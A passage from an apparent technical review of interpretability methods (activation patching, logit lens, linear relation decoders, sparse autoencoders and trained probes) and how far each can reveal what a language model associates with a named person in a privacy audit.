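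They first needed examples whose origin they could be fairly sure of. For recalled facts, they took correct answers about subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views. They kept an answer only if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases and showed no sign of a shortcut. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with Singapore. For heuristic answers, they used invented names, which the model can't have memorised anything about. GPT-2 XL predicted Japanese citizenship for Hirashima Hideyoshi because of the name, and Canadian citizenship for Balo Windhair because of the prompt's wording. For guesses, they used answers that appeared for only one paraphrase of a prompt about an obscure real subject. A fourth group contained ordinary sentences that didn't call for a fact.

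The traces for recalled facts showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name, as Meng and colleagues had reported. Heuristic answers had no such peak. For guesses and ordinary sentences, the important activations were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. Blocking the prompt's last token from attending to the name lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses, but had little effect on heuristic answers.

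When Saynova and colleagues mixed recalled, heuristic and guessed answers in equal parts, the average again showed a peak at the name, even though about two thirds of the examples didn't have one. An average trace can therefore make it look as if a model retrieves facts in one place when it produces most of its answers in other ways. This may affect earlier results, because Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL might rely on a shortcut for 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact statements it completes correctly.

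They tested whether traces could classify individual answers by training a small neural network on the effects measured at the first and last tokens of the name and at the last token of the prompt. The network chose among the four groups and was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 25% for random choice. For Llama 2 7B, it correctly identified 218 of 250 recalled facts, but it also labelled 23 of 250 heuristic answers and 25 of 250 guesses as recalled.

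That error rate is too high for an auditor who expects few memorised facts. Suppose a list for a private person has 100 attributes, of which the model memorised ten and inferred or guessed the rest. At the error rates for Llama 2 7B, the classifier would correctly label about nine of the ten as recalled, but would also mislabel about nine of the other 90 as recalled. About half of its "recalled" labels would be wrong.

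The classifier could perform even worse on a private person, because it may partly detect whether the name appeared in the model's training data rather than whether the model recalled the fact. Its examples of recall all concerned fairly well-known subjects, and its examples of heuristic answers all concerned invented ones. None involved a fact the model had memorised about an obscure person, which is the most important case for a privacy audit to detect. The 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL also covered only 191 facts, so the test may have included rewordings of facts from the classifier's training set. A fairer test would be to train target models on biographies of invented people with some attributes withheld, then check whether the classifier separates the attributes the biographies stated from those the model inferred.

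A simpler useful check is to add noise to the name and see whether the model's original answer stays likely. Saynova and colleagues found 22 CounterFact statements for which the noise made the original answer more likely, and another 37 for which it reduced the probability by less than 40%. One prompt said that a subject was "affiliated with the religion of", and the model always answered Islam. When an answer stays likely despite the noise, it comes mostly from the rest of the prompt, and an auditor should be reluctant to list it as an association with the person.

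### The choice of corruption

Patching recovers only what the corruption removed, so the result depends on how the auditor corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues report similar traces under different noise settings. But an auditor can replace the name instead of adding noise, and then the choice of replacement changes what the experiment tests.

An auditor might test the attribute (Maria Silva, country, Brazil). Replacing her name with a typical Korean one will probably lower the probability of "Brazil", and copying in the clean activation at "Silva" will restore it. That would happen even if the model stores nothing about her and simply links Portuguese-looking names to Brazil. If the replacement is João Silva, the model may answer "Brazil" in both runs. There is then nothing to restore, and the denominator of the normalised effect is close to zero. Comparing the two experiments helps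 to separate an association with this person from one with names like hers. WikiMem's correction for similar names works on the same principle but needs only output probabilities.

The same model can appear to use two different methods depending on which corrupted input the researcher picks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe this problem in a simpler setting. They trained models to follow the order of several objects through a series of rearrangements. One strategy the models learned was to compute separately whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (the parity). If the corrupted sequence has the same parity as the original, patching can't reveal that part of the computation, because the corruption didn't change it. If the parity differs, the patching map has a different shape.

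### Backup components

The auditor can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the answer disappears. If the answer remains, the patched component may still matter, because another component that is normally inactive may have compensated for the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and colleagues that found such backup behaviour in large language models.

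A weak effect therefore doesn't rule out an association. Removing one component's contribution may leave the probability of "pizza" at 30% because the link to Maria Silva depends on other components too. Testing in both directions helps, as does replacing the whole activation at a token instead of one component's output.

### Patching part of an activation

Researchers often want to know which part of an activation carries a particular piece of information. Instead of copying all of it, they can copy only its component along one direction *v*, a vector of length one. To patch from run *A* into run *B*:

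$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v^{\top}x_A - v^{\top}x_B)\,v$$

A search can find the direction that changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction may affect the output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose a toy network takes an input *x*, computes three hidden numbers, *x*, 0 and *x*, multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The output is always *x*, and all of it comes through the third number. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is 0 for every input. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching the values for 5 into the run on 1, along a direction that gives equal weight to the first two numbers, produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

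The patch looks successful because the output is exactly what it would be for an input of 5, but it did not change the third number, which normally carries the information. Instead, the difference in the first number pushed the second away from zero and activated a dormant path.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Rome instead of Paris. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Copying the entire MLP activation also had almost no effect, which suggests that the layer doesn't normally carry the fact.

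They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of this kind. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention scored below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. ROME can therefore create a new path in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where the traces were weak.

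In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these results illusions. The group includes developers of the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argued that the patches reveal real facts about the geometry of a network's activations, and that a direction that carries information will often have a part that later layers ignore. In their example, which uses the same toy network, patching only the third number, which carries the signal, changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the ignored part of that direction reduces the output to 1.8, so the test for an illusion wrongly rejects the direction that carries the signal.

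The example is weaker than it looks, because the output returns to 5 if the remaining part of the direction is scaled back to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation does rescale this part, but they expected rescaling to make the problem worse. The toy network doesn't resolve the dispute, because it has only one output, so the dormant path would also pass the rescaled test.

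Wu and colleagues also object to the result on a task in which GPT-2 has to choose between two names in a sentence. Patching an MLP direction switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect significant for a single component, since the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Without the ignored part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. On factual recall, Makelov and colleagues' patches did change the model's answers.

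Both sides accept that patching one direction can produce an effect that patching the whole MLP activation does not. That is enough reason for caution in an audit, whether or not "illusion" is a fair word, because a path that is active only during the experiment is poor evidence of what the model associates with a name in normal use. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, the running sum that all layers add to, because later computation at that token has to pass through it. In the task with two names, a direction they found there passed all the checks that the MLP direction failed.

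### Larger models and automated experiments

The models in these fact-tracing studies have 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and are much smaller and older than today's leading models. Saynova and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-2 XL and both versions of Llama 2, which suggests that the basic pattern isn't specific to one model. Individual neurons may matter less as models grow, since Niu and colleagues found that suppressing grammatical neurons had a weaker effect in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

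Experiments on larger models also take more work to interpret, but AI systems can now do some of that work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs patching experiments, runs them and revises its explanations. They gave it components that earlier studies had linked to six tasks, and it used about 14 tool calls to analyse each one. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones, although Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses.

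Some disagreements exposed problems in the human research. An earlier study had described one attention component in a small model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 other texts and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them. These tasks didn't involve facts about named entities, but the same risk applies to an audit. A component that seems to supply Maria Silva's favourite food in one set of prompts may do something else in another, so the auditor should test the explanation on new prompts.

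### Checking a list of attributes

Patching can strengthen the evidence for an attribute already on an auditor's list. If adding noise to the name makes "pizza" much less likely, and restoring the activation at "Silva" makes it likely again, the answer depends on information the model computed from the name. Replacing her name with similar ones shows whether the association is specific to that name. If restoring the activation has the largest effect in the middle layers, that adds some evidence of memorisation, subject to the error rates above.

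Patching can't produce the list, because the auditor has to choose a relation before writing the prompt and an attribute before measuring its probability. Each patched run gives a probability for every next token, so the auditor could look for other foods that become more likely. But the patch is designed to restore the clean run's answer, and the auditor has already seen that run's probabilities. If the clean run shows no sign of an association with Scrabble, restoring its activations in a damaged copy of the prompt is unlikely to reveal one.

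The method also suits some attributes better than others, because the fact-tracing studies mostly measure the probability of one token directly after a short prompt. A country or a food often fits this format, but the accusation against Holmen, which includes several victims and a prison sentence, does not. An auditor could test part of it by giving the model "Arve Hjalmar Holmen was convicted of" and measuring the probability of "murder" with and without noise in his name. If the probability barely changed, the word "convicted" in the prompt would explain the answer better than any association with him. This test requires access to the model's activations, but an auditor with only output probabilities could get much of the same evidence by replacing his name with invented Norwegian names.

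## Reading attributes from the internal representation of a name

Patching tests an attribute the auditor already has in mind. But if the vector at "Silva" encodes pizza before the model reaches "favourite food", it may also encode jazz, Scrabble and Brazil. An auditor could then run the model on a neutral text such as "My name is Maria Silva", read that one vector, and find several attributes without asking about any of them. Whether this works depends on how much information the model adds to the vector and how much of that information a tool can turn into words.

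### Three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 CounterFact statements that each model completes correctly. They describe three steps. First, the model adds many attributes to the vector at the last token of the name, which they call subject enrichment. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract one attribute from the name's vector. For "Maria Silva's favourite food is", the vector at "Silva" would collect attributes such as pizza and jazz, and attention would copy pizza to "is".

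The evidence for this order comes from blocking attention. The researchers stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens, across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the name reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last token before the attribute does.

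Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to names, because these models rely heavily on the first token of any text, and a name often comes first. When the researchers left the first token unblocked, the largest drop was 40%, but the order of the two peaks stayed the same. They also tested the tokens within a name separately. The answer usually stayed the same if the model could still attend to the last token, which supports reading the vector at "Silva" rather than "Maria".

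### The attributes rate

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the name's vector into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. They compared these with a set of words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the name, leaving out common words and very short fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear in this set:

$$\text{attributes rate}(s)=\frac{|T_{50}(s)\cap A_s|}{50}$$

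Here *T*₅₀(*s*) is the set of the top 50 tokens for the entity *s*, and *A*ₛ is the set of tokens from Wikipedia, about 1,150 per entity for GPT-2 XL.

Before the first layer, the average of the vectors for a name's tokens had an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP layers lowered the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. The relative contributions of MLPs and attention may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last token of the name. An auditor who reads the residual stream gets the output of both attention and MLPs.

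The rate is closer to precision, because it divides by the number of tokens reported. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the vector reveals half of what the model associates with the name. If all 1,150 tokens from Wikipedia were attributes the model held, the 25 matches would be about 2% of them. Many of those tokens aren't attributes, so the true completeness is unknown. The Wikipedia set also leaves out false associations, so if a model did link Holmen to murder, the word "murder" would count as an error.

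Another of their measurements is more informative about how complete the list is. When an attention layer extracted the model's answer, the researchers checked where that answer ranked in the projection of the name's vector. The average rank was 999.5. A few very low-ranked answers may have skewed this average, but a list of 50 tokens clearly omits many attributes that the model later produces.

### Recall as a sum of several contributions

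Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that attention separates the requested attribute from the others much less cleanly than Geva and colleagues' account suggests. Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and measured how much each component adds to the score, or logit, of each possible next token. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which each move different information between tokens.

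Some attention heads attend to the name and raise the scores of the same attributes whatever the question is. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as capital cities, without raising the right one more than the rest. A third group does both, and MLPs at the last token also raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation. The correct answer scores highest because all of these components contribute to its score.

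Suppose the heads that read "Maria Silva" add 2 to the logits of both "pizza" and "jazz", and the heads that read "favourite food" add 2 to the logits of "pizza" and "sushi". "Pizza" then has a logit of 4, and the other two have 2. The ratio between two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so "pizza" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "jazz" or "sushi".

Jazz gained probability even though the question was about food. Chughtai and colleagues found attributes from other relations among the models' top output tokens. An auditor could therefore look below the top answer for words that don't fit the question and check whether they disappear when an invented name replaces Maria Silva's. This check requires only output probabilities, so a white-box method should have to outperform it. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of well-known facts,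 and it is unclear how often the check would work for a private person.

### Looking for facts in individual neurons

If each neuron had a clear role in enrichment, an auditor could list a person's attributes by checking which neurons respond to the name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team attempted this kind of analysis in *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts. They reduced the recall of athletes' sports to five MLP layers. Given an athlete's first name and surname, these layers identify the sport as baseball, basketball or American football with 86% accuracy.

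The simplest hypothesis was that certain neurons respond only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and then add all the model's stored information about him. To test this, the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. If the same neurons supplied all nine, a neuron that mattered for one fact should matter for the others. Instead, the effects on different facts were almost unrelated, apart from a moderate correlation between two facts that were both years.

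The team also tested whether the neurons that contribute directly to the answer are the ones that combine the two names. Many of these neurons responded more to a full name than their responses to its parts would predict. But in the median neuron, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

One neuron seemed to have a readable meaning. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it made the model worse at predicting their sport. But it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team concluded that they had mostly failed to work out how these layers look up facts. An auditor is more likely to succeed by reading the vector these layers produce than by decoding their neurons.

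### Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to read that vector is the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used for the attributes rate. A model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(U h_i^{l})$$

Here *U* is the output matrix, *h* is the activation at token *i* and layer *l*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the vector. The auditor needs no training data or list of relations, and gets a ranking of every token in the vocabulary.

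For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2 XL's top tokens at layer 25 included "Jr", "era" and "stars". By layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers", one of his teams, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams he never played for. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The ranking lists words but doesn't show how they relate to the person. If "pizza" appears for Maria Silva, she might like it, sell it or be allergic to it, and the auditor has to prompt the model to find out. Many attributes also take several tokens, so the list may contain "Wash" for Washington, and an accusation like the one against Holmen would at best appear as scattered words. The method is least accurate in early layers, where the vectors are furthest from the form that the output matrix is trained to decode. In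 late layers, the vector at "Silva" increasingly serves to predict the next word of the text, which may have nothing to do with her.

### Linear relation decoders

An auditor who wants "favourite food: pizza" instead of just "pizza" can build a separate decoder for each relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, showed that a simple one often works. Let **s** be the vector at the last token of the name, and let *F*(**s**) be the vector from which the model predicts its answer when the prompt asks about the relation. *F* covers many layers of computation, but for some relations one matrix and one added vector approximate it well:

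$$F(\mathbf{s})\approx \beta W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

To estimate *W* and **b**, the researchers took eight examples of a relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. For each one, they computed the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. They then averaged:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{b}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(\mathbf{s}_i)-J_i\mathbf{s}_i\right]$$

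The auditor runs a new name's vector through the decoder, then applies the model's output matrix to rank possible values. The decoder comes from the target model's own computation, so it is less likely than a trained classifier to have learned the answers itself.

*W* underestimates how much the output varies between entities, and the factor *β* corrects for this. For GPT-J, setting *β* to 2.25 raised average agreement with the model's own answers from 43% to 59%. If *β* is too low, the part of the formula that is the same for every entity dominates, and the decoder returns nearly the same value for every name.

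Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. For 48% of the relations, the decoder reproduced the model's answer for most entities. It also worked when they took the vector from a text containing only the name, as an auditor would want to do. The choice of layer matters, though. When the relation was the sport a professional athlete plays, the decoder worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly.

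They also tested whether the model uses the information that the decoder reads. They ran the decoder in reverse to compute how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that it would decode to "guitar". With the changed vector, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits tended to succeed for relations where the decoder's output matched the model's.

These results don't show that a decoder finds more than prompting does. The researchers kept only facts that the model already answered correctly when prompted, and for GPT-J these were fewer than half of the factual examples. The decoder was scored on whether it gave the same answer as the model, so even a perfect score would only have reproduced the results of a behavioural audit.

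They came closest to finding hidden facts with the attribute lens, which applies a relation decoder to activations while the model processes some other text. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that Oslo is the capital of England, and then asked about the same fact. GPT-J's top answer was true 2% of the time, but the attribute lens ranked the true value first 54% of the time. This shows that a model's activations can contain a fact that its answer contradicts. But GPT-J answered all of these questions correctly without the falsehood, so an auditor could have learned the same facts by asking directly.

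Some of the best decoders also worked on first names alone. They matched GPT-J's answers 92% of the time for likely birthplace and 80% for religion. A decoder returns a value even when the model has learned nothing about the person, so the auditor needs to test similar and invented names, as with prompting.

### A readout that doesn't need the relation

Linear decoders require the auditor to choose the relations in advance. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) introduces the entity lens, which removes that requirement. The lens averages the Jacobians computed for entities of one type, such as people, in the prompt "[name] is known for". It then applies the averaged matrix to a new name's vector and projects the result onto the vocabulary.

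One version first subtracts the vectors of the reference entities, so that the list shows what sets this person apart. The list then depends on which references are chosen. Comparing a French person with a Spanish one raises "French" on the list, while comparing them with another French person lowers it. An auditor who compared Maria Silva only with other Brazilians could miss that the model associates her with Brazil.

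Rohweder and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model, and recorded how often the true value appeared in the lens's top five tokens. They also had the model write a 90-token continuation of each of two open-ended prompts about each entity, and recorded how often a distinctive word from the true value appeared in either continuation. The table shows these results alongside those for Hernandez and colleagues' GPT-J decoders.

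| Relation | Linear decoder agrees with GPT-J | Entity lens has the true value in its top five | Free text mentions the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88% | 42% | 29% |
| Person's professional sport | 76% | 36% | 69% |
| Person's university | 64% | 0% | 32% |
| Person's occupation | 49% | 12% | 25% |
| Landmark's country | 36% | 30% | 56% |
| Company's headquarters | 21% | 2% | 23% |
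| Person's mother | 14% | 1% | 10% |
| Person's father | 7% | 1% | 11% |

The decoder figures aren't comparable with the others, because they come from a different model and count only facts that the model gets right. The last two columns are more comparable, and free text did better for 12 of the 14 relations that Rohweder and colleagues tested. Free text had an advantage, because up to 180 tokens can mention more facts than a list of five. Still, an auditor who wanted these facts would have done better to let the model write two short paragraphs.

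The decoder's 64% for universities is also less impressive than it looks, because both studies scored only the first token of each answer and many university names start with the same token. OLMo-3-7B's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

Decoders worked worst for parents, who are more specific to the individual than a sport or a native language. Rohweder and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Across 28 relations, linear decoders worked better when the entity lens ranked the model's answers higher, with a correlation of 0.74. The lens uses no information about the relation, so a decoder's success seems to depend largely on how prominent the attribute already is in the name's vector. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that decoders work better when the entity and the value often appear together in the training data. Both findings are discouraging for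 a privacy audit, because a private person's attributes are usually not prominent in the name's vector and seldom appear with the name in the training data.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into parts that may each have a readable meaning. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from one layer of the target model as a sum of a few learned directions:

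$$h\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_j f_j(h)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Each direction **d**ⱼ is a feature, and *f*ⱼ(*h*) is how strongly it is active. Training penalises active features, so nearly all the *f*ⱼ(*h*) are zero for any given activation *h*. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For the vector at "Silva", an auditor would get a short list of active features, perhaps labelled "Portuguese surnames" or "board games". The auditor doesn't have to choose the relations in advance, and a feature can represent an idea that no single token expresses.

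The list depends on the autoencoder as well as the target model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, covers several known failures of autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. One concept may split into several narrower features, or a general feature may stay inactive because a specific one has taken over part of its role. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. So a missing "board games" feature doesn't show that the model has no link between Maria Silva and Scrabble.

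An autoencoder is also unlikely to have a feature for one private person, because a model can recognise far more names than a typical autoencoder has features, and training favours features that help rebuild many activations. At best, Maria Silva's vector would activate general features for Brazil, pizza and jazz, and the auditor would have to work out how each relates to her.

Features may be more useful for telling whether the model recognises a name at all. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) cites work in which Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a feature reflecting how much a model knows about an entity. Google DeepMind's team found a related signal without autoencoders. The names of known athletes produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames.

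A recognition signal like this could help an auditor interpret the attributes that other tools return, though it gives none itself. If a decoder gives "Brazil" for Maria Silva and the model shows no sign of recognising her name, the model probably inferred the answer from how the name looks. If the model does recognise the name, the result is harder to interpret, because it may be recognising a more famous Maria Silva. The signal may also be weak for someone who appears on only three web pages, even if the model has learned a damaging fact about them.

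### Whether one vector represents the whole name

All of these methods depend on the vector at "Silva" representing Maria Silva rather than people called Silva in general. Morand and colleagues tested whether a single vector can identify a multi-token name. They took the activation at the name's last token and inserted it into a new run of the same model, followed by a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The model had to reconstruct the earlier tokens from the activation alone.

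The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a set of news articles exactly. The best model reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models seem to treat names as units. Activations from the middle layers worked best. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

For less common names, the vector often didn't contain the full name. When models also had the original text, they could copy the name from it, and Phi-2 reproduced it exactly 93% of the time. This suggests that a model doesn't always need to store a rare name in one vector, since attention can read the earlier tokens. Averaging the vectors for all of a name's tokens made the name easier to reconstruct but made relations to other entities harder to decode.

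Morand and colleagues also trained linear maps from one entity's vector to another's, using 50 examples per relation. The landmark-to-country map led to the country's exact name for 74% of the landmarks it had not seen. They included only facts the model could already recall, so this result also shows that the vector carries relational knowledge, but not that reading the vector reveals more than prompting would.

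An auditor could use the reconstruction test as a preliminary check. If the target model can't recover "Maria Silva" from the vector, the attributes in it may belong to other people called Silva. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that OLMo-3-7B confused obscure actors with better-known entities that had the same last name. Even if the model recovers the full name, the attributes may belong to a different Maria Silva, since many people have that name.

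### Attributes that the name's vector doesn't reveal

A model can hold an attribute that no linear decoder finds. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that relations with very many possible values may need a more complicated computation over several layers. A more powerful decoder might read such attributes, but it would need training, and it could then learn the answers from its training data instead of reading them from the target model.

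Some attributes may not be in the name's vector. Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads in GPT-2 XL store links between names and attributes in their weights. For 30.2% of the answers that attention extracted, they identified a head whose weights linked part of the name to the answer. Such a head can supply the attribute when a later token attends to the name, so part of the association may appear only after a question. An auditor who reads the vector at "Silva" in "My name is Maria Silva" would miss that part.

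The text before the name also affects which attributes the vector contains. In "The badminton player Maria Silva", the vector at "Silva" may contain attributes that are missing after a neutral introduction, so reading it after several introductions could make the list more complete. As with descriptions added to a prompt, the auditor should check each introduction with an invented name.

Reading a name's representation can also miss a fact because of the direction in which the model learned it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The winner of the Porto Scrabble championship was Maria Silva". The model may learn to produce her name after a mention of the championship without learning to produce the championship after her name. The vector at "Silva" would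 then contain nothing about the championship for any tool to read.

Chughtai and colleagues think their account of recall partly explains this. Training on a sentence strengthens the enrichment of the vector for the item that comes first and the heads that extract the item that comes second. Neither change helps the model recall the first item from the second. Models also typically use separate matrices to read and produce tokens, so recognising "Maria Silva" in a text and writing it are different tasks. They call their evidence indirect, but it fits the large number of marriages that GPTKB records in only one direction.

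To find these associations, the auditor has to start from the attribute. For Holmen, the auditor could give the model the prompt "The Norwegian man who murdered two of his children was" and compare the probability of his name with those of invented Norwegian names. If his name were much more likely, the model would hold the false association even if the auditor couldn't find it in his name's activation.

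## Trained probes, and whether models know more than they say

Linear decoders missed some attributes that GPT-J gave correctly when prompted, such as the names of chief executives. An auditor could instead train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations with known labels. A probe can detect any pattern in the activations that correlates with the label, including patterns that never affect the model's output, so researchers often use probes to test whether models encode information that their outputs don't reveal.

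### Training and testing a probe

Suppose an auditor wants a probe that detects whether the model links a person to Brazil. The auditor runs the model on "My name is" followed by each of several hundred names, saves the activation at the last token of each name, and labels it 1 for Brazil or 0 for any other country. A linear probe then computes

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

Here **h** is the activation, **w** is a learned vector of the same length, *b* is a learned number, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to bring *p* close to the labels. The auditor usually trains one probe per layer, picks the best layer using a second set of names, and measures accuracy on a third.

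A probe trained on labels from Wikidata learns to predict true facts, while one trained on the target model's answers learns to predict what the model associates with each name. The model's answers are better labels for an audit, but the auditor can only collect them by prompting.

Researchers use probes for three purposes. An attribute probe, like the one for Brazil, predicts one attribute from a name's activation. A knowledge probe predicts how much the model knows about an entity. A correctness probe predicts whether an answer is right. Attribute probes are the most obvious choice for an audit, but each relation needs its own labelled examples. To probe for Maria Silva's favourite board game, the auditor would need examples of many other people whose favourite games the model has learned.

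### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe that is right 90% of the time may have learned the task from its training labels. To test for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. It then gave each distinct word a random part of speech and trained the same probes on those labels. ELMo can't have learned random labels, so a probe can only succeed on this control task by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

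| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's 97.3% accuracy on the real task was no better than the linear probe's, and it is weak evidence about ELMo because the MLP also memorised random labels almost perfectly. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective.

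Selectivity also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Random labels are easier to memorise when the activations clearly identify the word, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that those in ELMo's first layer do. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on that layer than on the second, but less selective.

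Testing on new names is a more direct way to rule out memorisation. A probe can't predict Maria Silva's random label from other people's random labels, so its accuracy on random labels should fall to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this pattern on an artificial task with two possible labels. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 49.8% to 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored almost 100%.

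Even with new names, the Brazil probe may still rely on a shortcut, such as how a name looks. A useful control is to train the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same names. If the second probe does just as well, the target model's activations probably contain nothing specific to that model.

A causal check tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. The auditor changes the activation along the probe's direction **w** and sees whether the model's answer changes, much as Hernandez and colleagues made GPT-J say that Miles Davis played the guitar. As with patching, a lack of effect doesn't show that the model ignores the information. *Refit the Probe* warns that removing the direction once isn't enough to show that the model needs it. The auditor should also train a new probe on what remains and see whether it can still find the information.

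### Estimating how much a model knows

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) built a knowledge probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities). They ran the target model on "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the activations at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each number to between 0 and 1 across the set of entities, averaged the three vectors, and trained a linear probe on the result.

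One version learned to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly. The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and the test entities were not in the training set. Its predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. A second version predicted FActScore, the share of claims in a model-written biography that the person's Wikipedia page supports. Its correlations were 0.66 and 0.77 for the two models tested.

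Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with Wikipedia page views, which had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with question-answering accuracy. This comparison favours KEEN, because a few famous entities get most of the views, and a straight line fits such skewed data badly. Taking the logarithm of page views raised their correlation with FActScore for one model, Vicuna 13B, to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better in the other tests, so the activations contain information about the model's knowledge beyond the entity's fame.

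KEEN scores also rose when the model learned more about an entity. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on questions about the entity rose by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its KEEN score rose by 0.18.

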